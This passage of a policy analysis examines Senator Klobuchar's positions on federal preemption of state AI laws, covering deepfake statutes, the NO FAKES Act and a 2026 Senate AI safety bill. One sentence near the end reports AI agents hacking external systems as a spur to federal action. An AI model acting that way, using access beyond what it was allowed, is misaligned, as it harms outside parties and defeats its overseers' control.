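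|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's election deepfake law | Prosecutions safe; court orders less certain | In doubt: no exemption for criminal laws | In doubt, but only if the state took the new money |
| ELVIS Act: voice right | Probably safe as generally applicable law | Probably safe as generally applicable law | Probably safe; named in the exemption |
| ELVIS Act: clause on tools | Arguable, with a good case for survival | Arguable | In doubt because of the burden test, but only if the state took the new money |

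### What ordinary law would have covered

Obernolte told the state attorneys general that ordinary laws against deception "would continue to be enforceable", as quoted in Privacy Daily's *House Republican*. The exemption did aim to do this, and it would have preserved a good deal of the law that applies to digital replicas. A fake celebrity endorsement is a deceptive business practice whatever technology produced it, and older publicity laws often cover it too.

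His answer is much weaker for election deepfakes. A voter who shares a fabricated video of a candidate is usually not doing business, so consumer protection law mostly doesn't cover it. The candidate could sue for defamation under common law, but the election would be over before the case was decided. States wrote laws like Minnesota's to fill this gap. Klobuchar's general worry about losing state laws was justified here, especially for states such as Montana and Arizona, whose civil laws refer to AI. Frazier and Thierer suggested that states could redraft their laws in neutral terms. Minnesota had largely done so already, but it was still uncertain how the Senate versions would affect its law.

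### Challenges under the First Amendment

Opponents have also challenged these laws in court as restrictions on free speech. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued over Minnesota's law in 2024. Kohls had posted an AI-generated video of Kamala Harris with a parody label, and Franson had reshared a copy without the label. On 9 February 2026 a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld a refusal to suspend the law during the case. The judges did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) show. They found that Kohls had no standing to sue, since a labelled parody is not a deepfake under the statute, and that Franson, who had voted for the law, had waited 16 months without a good explanation. Bloomberg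 Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that Minnesota can keep enforcing the law for now. The plaintiffs' lawyers, in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), say the court has since denied a rehearing and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a suit by X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company. *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (Weld, 2025) reported that a judge denied X an early ruling in December 2025 because it had not shown that the law could harm it. X amended its complaint, and the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked the judge to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. In California, a federal judge granted Kohls a preliminary injunction in October 2024 in his challenge to similar legislation.

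## Does she oppose federal override of state AI laws in general?

Klobuchar does not oppose federal override in general. In April 2025, a month before she criticised the moratorium at the deepfakes hearing, she signed on to a bill that would override some state laws on digital replicas. In 2026 she negotiated with Republicans over another bill that would stop states from enforcing certain AI laws. She has objected to setting state laws aside when no federal law exists to replace them. That position is coherent but leaves much to judgment, and her own bills vary in how they treat state law.

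### The election deepfake bills of 2024

On 31 July 2024, less than 100 days before the presidential election, Klobuchar asked the Senate to pass two bills on AI in political campaigns. She asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block.

Her speech is in the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024). The first bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770), would have banned AI-generated deepfakes of federal candidates, except in parody, satire and news reporting, and would have let candidates sue whoever was responsible. Klobuchar said the companies endorsing the bill, including OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted to be able to point to a law that required them to take such material down. The second bill (S. 3875), which she sponsored with Murkowski, dealt with material that fell short of a deepfake. It would have made campaigns disclose their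 use of generative AI in advertisements, according to Issue One, a political reform group that supported both bills.

Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, objected to the first bill, calling it "overly broad." She said it would cover advertisements made with common image and video editing programs, and that its vague terms would deter protected speech. Klobuchar answered that lawyers from both parties had drafted it narrowly to survive in court, and that Josh Hawley, its lead Republican sponsor, would not have backed a radical bill. Fischer's objection was enough to stop the bill, and the second bill failed the same afternoon.

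In the speech Klobuchar said that "we cannot rely on a patchwork of State laws". She was concerned that state laws would leave many voters without legal protection. Eighteen states had acted by then, and she expected the total to reach about half, but voters everywhere else would have only the companies' voluntary commitments. Supporters of the moratorium made a similar-sounding argument a year later, but they objected that companies faced too many different rules. A new federal law can fill the gaps that concerned Klobuchar without removing any state law.

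She also told the Senate that "we are not talking about messing around with their State rules", because her bill covered only federal elections. The speech is therefore poor evidence that she favoured preemption in 2024. Some state laws also cover deepfakes of federal candidates, as the Minnesota lawsuit over the Harris video shows, but she did not say in the speech whether states could keep enforcing those laws once a federal ban covered the same videos.

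### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would take some power away from the states. Klobuchar reintroduced it in April 2025 with Blackburn, Tillis and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. According to a release from Klobuchar's office, the act would give people a property right in AI-generated replicas of themselves and hold liable anyone who produced a replica without permission. It would exempt some replicas because the First Amendment protects them.

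The act would also set up a takedown procedure for replicas that are already online. Platforms would have to remove a replica once the victim notifies them, so the victim wouldn't have to win a lawsuit first while the fake kept circulating. The Take It Down Act already works this way for intimate images.

The release adds that the act would "largely preempt State laws addressing digital replicas" to create a workable national standard. The bill as introduced would preempt less than "largely" suggests. It would spare claims under any state statute or common law on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025, as well as state statutes of any date that specifically cover sexually explicit or election-related replicas. It would therefore mainly preempt newer state laws that let people sue over ordinary commercial or artistic replicas.

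Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive under Klobuchar's own bill because it took effect in 2024. Minnesota's election deepfake law would survive because of both its date and its subject. Klobuchar warned in May that the moratorium would stop laws like Tennessee's. Her bill would keep Tennessee's law in force and give a Nashville singer a federal claim in addition to the state one.

These exemptions make the act less useful as a national standard. Companies would face every state law from before 2025 as well as the federal right, so the act would only stop the patchwork of inconsistent rules from growing. YouTube's witness at the May hearing had hoped it would remove the patchwork. The cutoff date is also hard to defend on principle. Tennessee keeps its law because it acted in 2024, while a state that passed an identical law in 2026 could not use it.

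### The rule she set out in December 2025

Klobuchar gave her fullest account of when federal law should override state law in a New York Times article. She wrote it after Trump announced that he would replace state AI laws with "One Rulebook" by executive order.

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), it directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", directed the Commerce Department to list problematic laws, and threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states that had them.

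In *State A.I. Laws Keep Us Safe. Trump’s Next Move Could Upend That*, Klobuchar wrote that "we can't supersede state protections until we have strong, enforceable federal standards". Once Congress has passed such standards, she continued, it should decide whether to preempt state laws or let them go further. She therefore sets two conditions for preemption: federal standards must already exist, and Congress must make the decision. The executive order met neither, because no federal standard existed and the president was acting without Congress. The moratorium met only the second, since Congress itself would have enacted it.

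In the article, Klobuchar also raised election deepfakes, which she had not mentioned in her May remarks. She listed laws in 28 states against deceptive political deepfakes among the state protections at risk, along with the ELVIS Act and Utah's rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI. She described the summer's moratorium and a failed effort to attach a moratorium to the annual defence bill as industry attempts to remove such protections.

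Markey introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act on 17 December, six days after Trump signed the order. Quiver Quantitative's bill-tracking page, *States' Right to Regulate AI Act* (2025), lists Klobuchar among the bill's ten cosponsors.

The order has had less effect than she feared. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, and ABC News reported that by June 2026 it had shown no sign of suing a state over an AI law or withholding money. States had introduced more AI bills that year than the year before.

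### How strong is strong enough?

Her rule answers the simplest charge of inconsistency, that Klobuchar accepts federal override when she has sponsored it and rejects it when Republicans have. The NO FAKES Act would put a federal right in place of the state laws it displaced, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them. She had welcomed Blackburn's version of this distinction in May, so she did not invent it in December to make her record look consistent.

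But she did not say what makes a federal standard "strong". Her earlier opposition to the moratorium and the executive order doesn't show how weak a standard she would reject, because neither included a federal standard. Without a definition, a senator who dislikes a preemption clause can always call the accompanying federal law too weak.

She was also unclear about whether federal standards on one AI harm would justify overriding state laws on another. The more sensible reading of her rule is that a federal law may displace state laws only on the harms it addresses, and only if it protects people about as well as they did. Read literally, the rule would let Congress override state deepfake laws after passing a strict law on AI-designed weapons, because strong federal AI standards would then exist. She can hardly have meant that, since it would leave voters with no protection against deepfakes.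 The NO FAKES Act probably meets the narrower test for digital replicas. The Take It Down Act covers only intimate images, so it would not justify displacing the ELVIS Act.

Her reasons for protecting state law are hard to reconcile with her reasons for overriding it. In the article she praised the states as laboratories of democracy. She wrote that new uses of AI would always lead some states to act before Washington did, and that "we should encourage" this. The NO FAKES Act would discourage early state action on digital replicas by blocking most new state claims, even those aimed at a kind of imitation that nobody had foreseen in 2025. She also mocked companies that expect to build superintelligence but say they cannot comply with "a handful of state laws". Yet her office defended the preemption clause in the NO FAKES Act as a way to create a workable national standard, which assumes that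 differing state laws are a burden. In the article she mentioned federal bills that would protect creators as the ELVIS Act does, but did not say that her own would preempt some state laws.

None of this makes her opposition to the moratorium insincere. A legislator can think that states should experiment and still give up some of that freedom in exchange for a federal right that covers everyone. But this means her case depends more on how good the federal law is than on a general belief in leaving AI to the states.

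### The AI safety bill of 2026

The first serious test of the word "strong" came in 2026, when Klobuchar negotiated an AI safety bill with Cruz and Senate majority leader John Thune of South Dakota. She said on 30 July that she and Thune would advance it "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). The bill built on their earlier one on AI innovation and accountability, which had cleared committee in the previous Congress.

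*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report of 11 September, gives the fullest account of the draft. Rozen spoke to Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would apply to the most advanced models, whose developers would have a "duty of care", meaning a legal obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted to let the federal government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. Two aides said the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on "certain risks posed by AI models".

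Klobuchar was working on this bill. Rozen identified Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar as the senators discussing it and called her the top Democrat involved. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Thune confirmed four days later that he was still working with her on an AI bill, and that Cruz said he was working on it too. A separate House bill from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Klobuchar's support for preemption in the Senate talks does not imply that she supports the House bill.

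The senators had not published their bill's text, so nobody outside the talks could list the state laws it would displace. An aide gave the example of a person using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. This suggests the bill would displace laws such as those California and New York passed in 2025, which require developers of large models to have protocols for preventing catastrophes. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 that added a review by an independent auditor.

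Laws on election deepfakes and digital replicas do not appear in the aides' description. They concern fraud on voters and the misuse of a person's identity, not dangers such as weapons design, so a clause limited to catastrophic risks would not affect them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that the draft would "override state AI laws", but that is broader than the Reuters report on which the article relied. It is still too early to call the deepfake laws safe, because no source describes an express exemption for deepfake or replica laws in this bill, and the drafts of the moratorium showed that a few words in an exemption can make a large difference.

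On the terms Reuters reported, the bill would fit Klobuchar's rule fairly well. Congress would make the decision, the preemption would cover roughly the same risks as the federal standard, and a power to block a model's release is stronger than a duty to write protocols. Illinois is the difficult case because its legislators wanted an outside auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. Klobuchar told Reuters that she wanted developers to work with government experts to "verify and test models". If the final bill made that testing mandatory, the testing could be at least as good as the Illinois audit it replaced. But if negotiators weakened the testing and kept the preemption clause, people in Illinois would lose protection, and Klobuchar would have trouble defending the bill by her own standard.

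Cantwell, who had fought the moratorium alongside her, already had doubts. She wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, and she opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Her public position on preemption was close to Klobuchar's rule, but the two could still disagree about whether a given draft satisfied it. Roll Call reported that Cantwell had given feedback but was not part of the talks in mid-September.

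The talks are also weak evidence for Klobuchar's claim that a patchwork of state laws pushes companies and Congress towards a federal law. State legislation kept growing after the Senate removed the moratorium, as her argument requires, but Rozen traced the pressure on Congress to reports of AI agents hacking external systems and to public warnings from researchers who had left leading companies. Both would have alarmed senators regardless of what the states had done.

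On 10 September, senators were considering introducing the bill as early as the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Within a day, Cantwell's concerns had reopened disagreements over how far it should go, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump had meanwhile dismissed the concern about AI risks as a "hoax", which gave Republicans a reason to hold back.

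There is no public sign that the senators had introduced the bill by early December 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), Senate Democrats were debating on 20 November how to set AI rules quickly in the next Congress, which suggests that they did not expect much from the current one. Klobuchar will not be in the Senate to negotiate those rules, because she won Minnesota's election for governor on 3 November and takes office on 4 January, as MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota’s next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026) reported.
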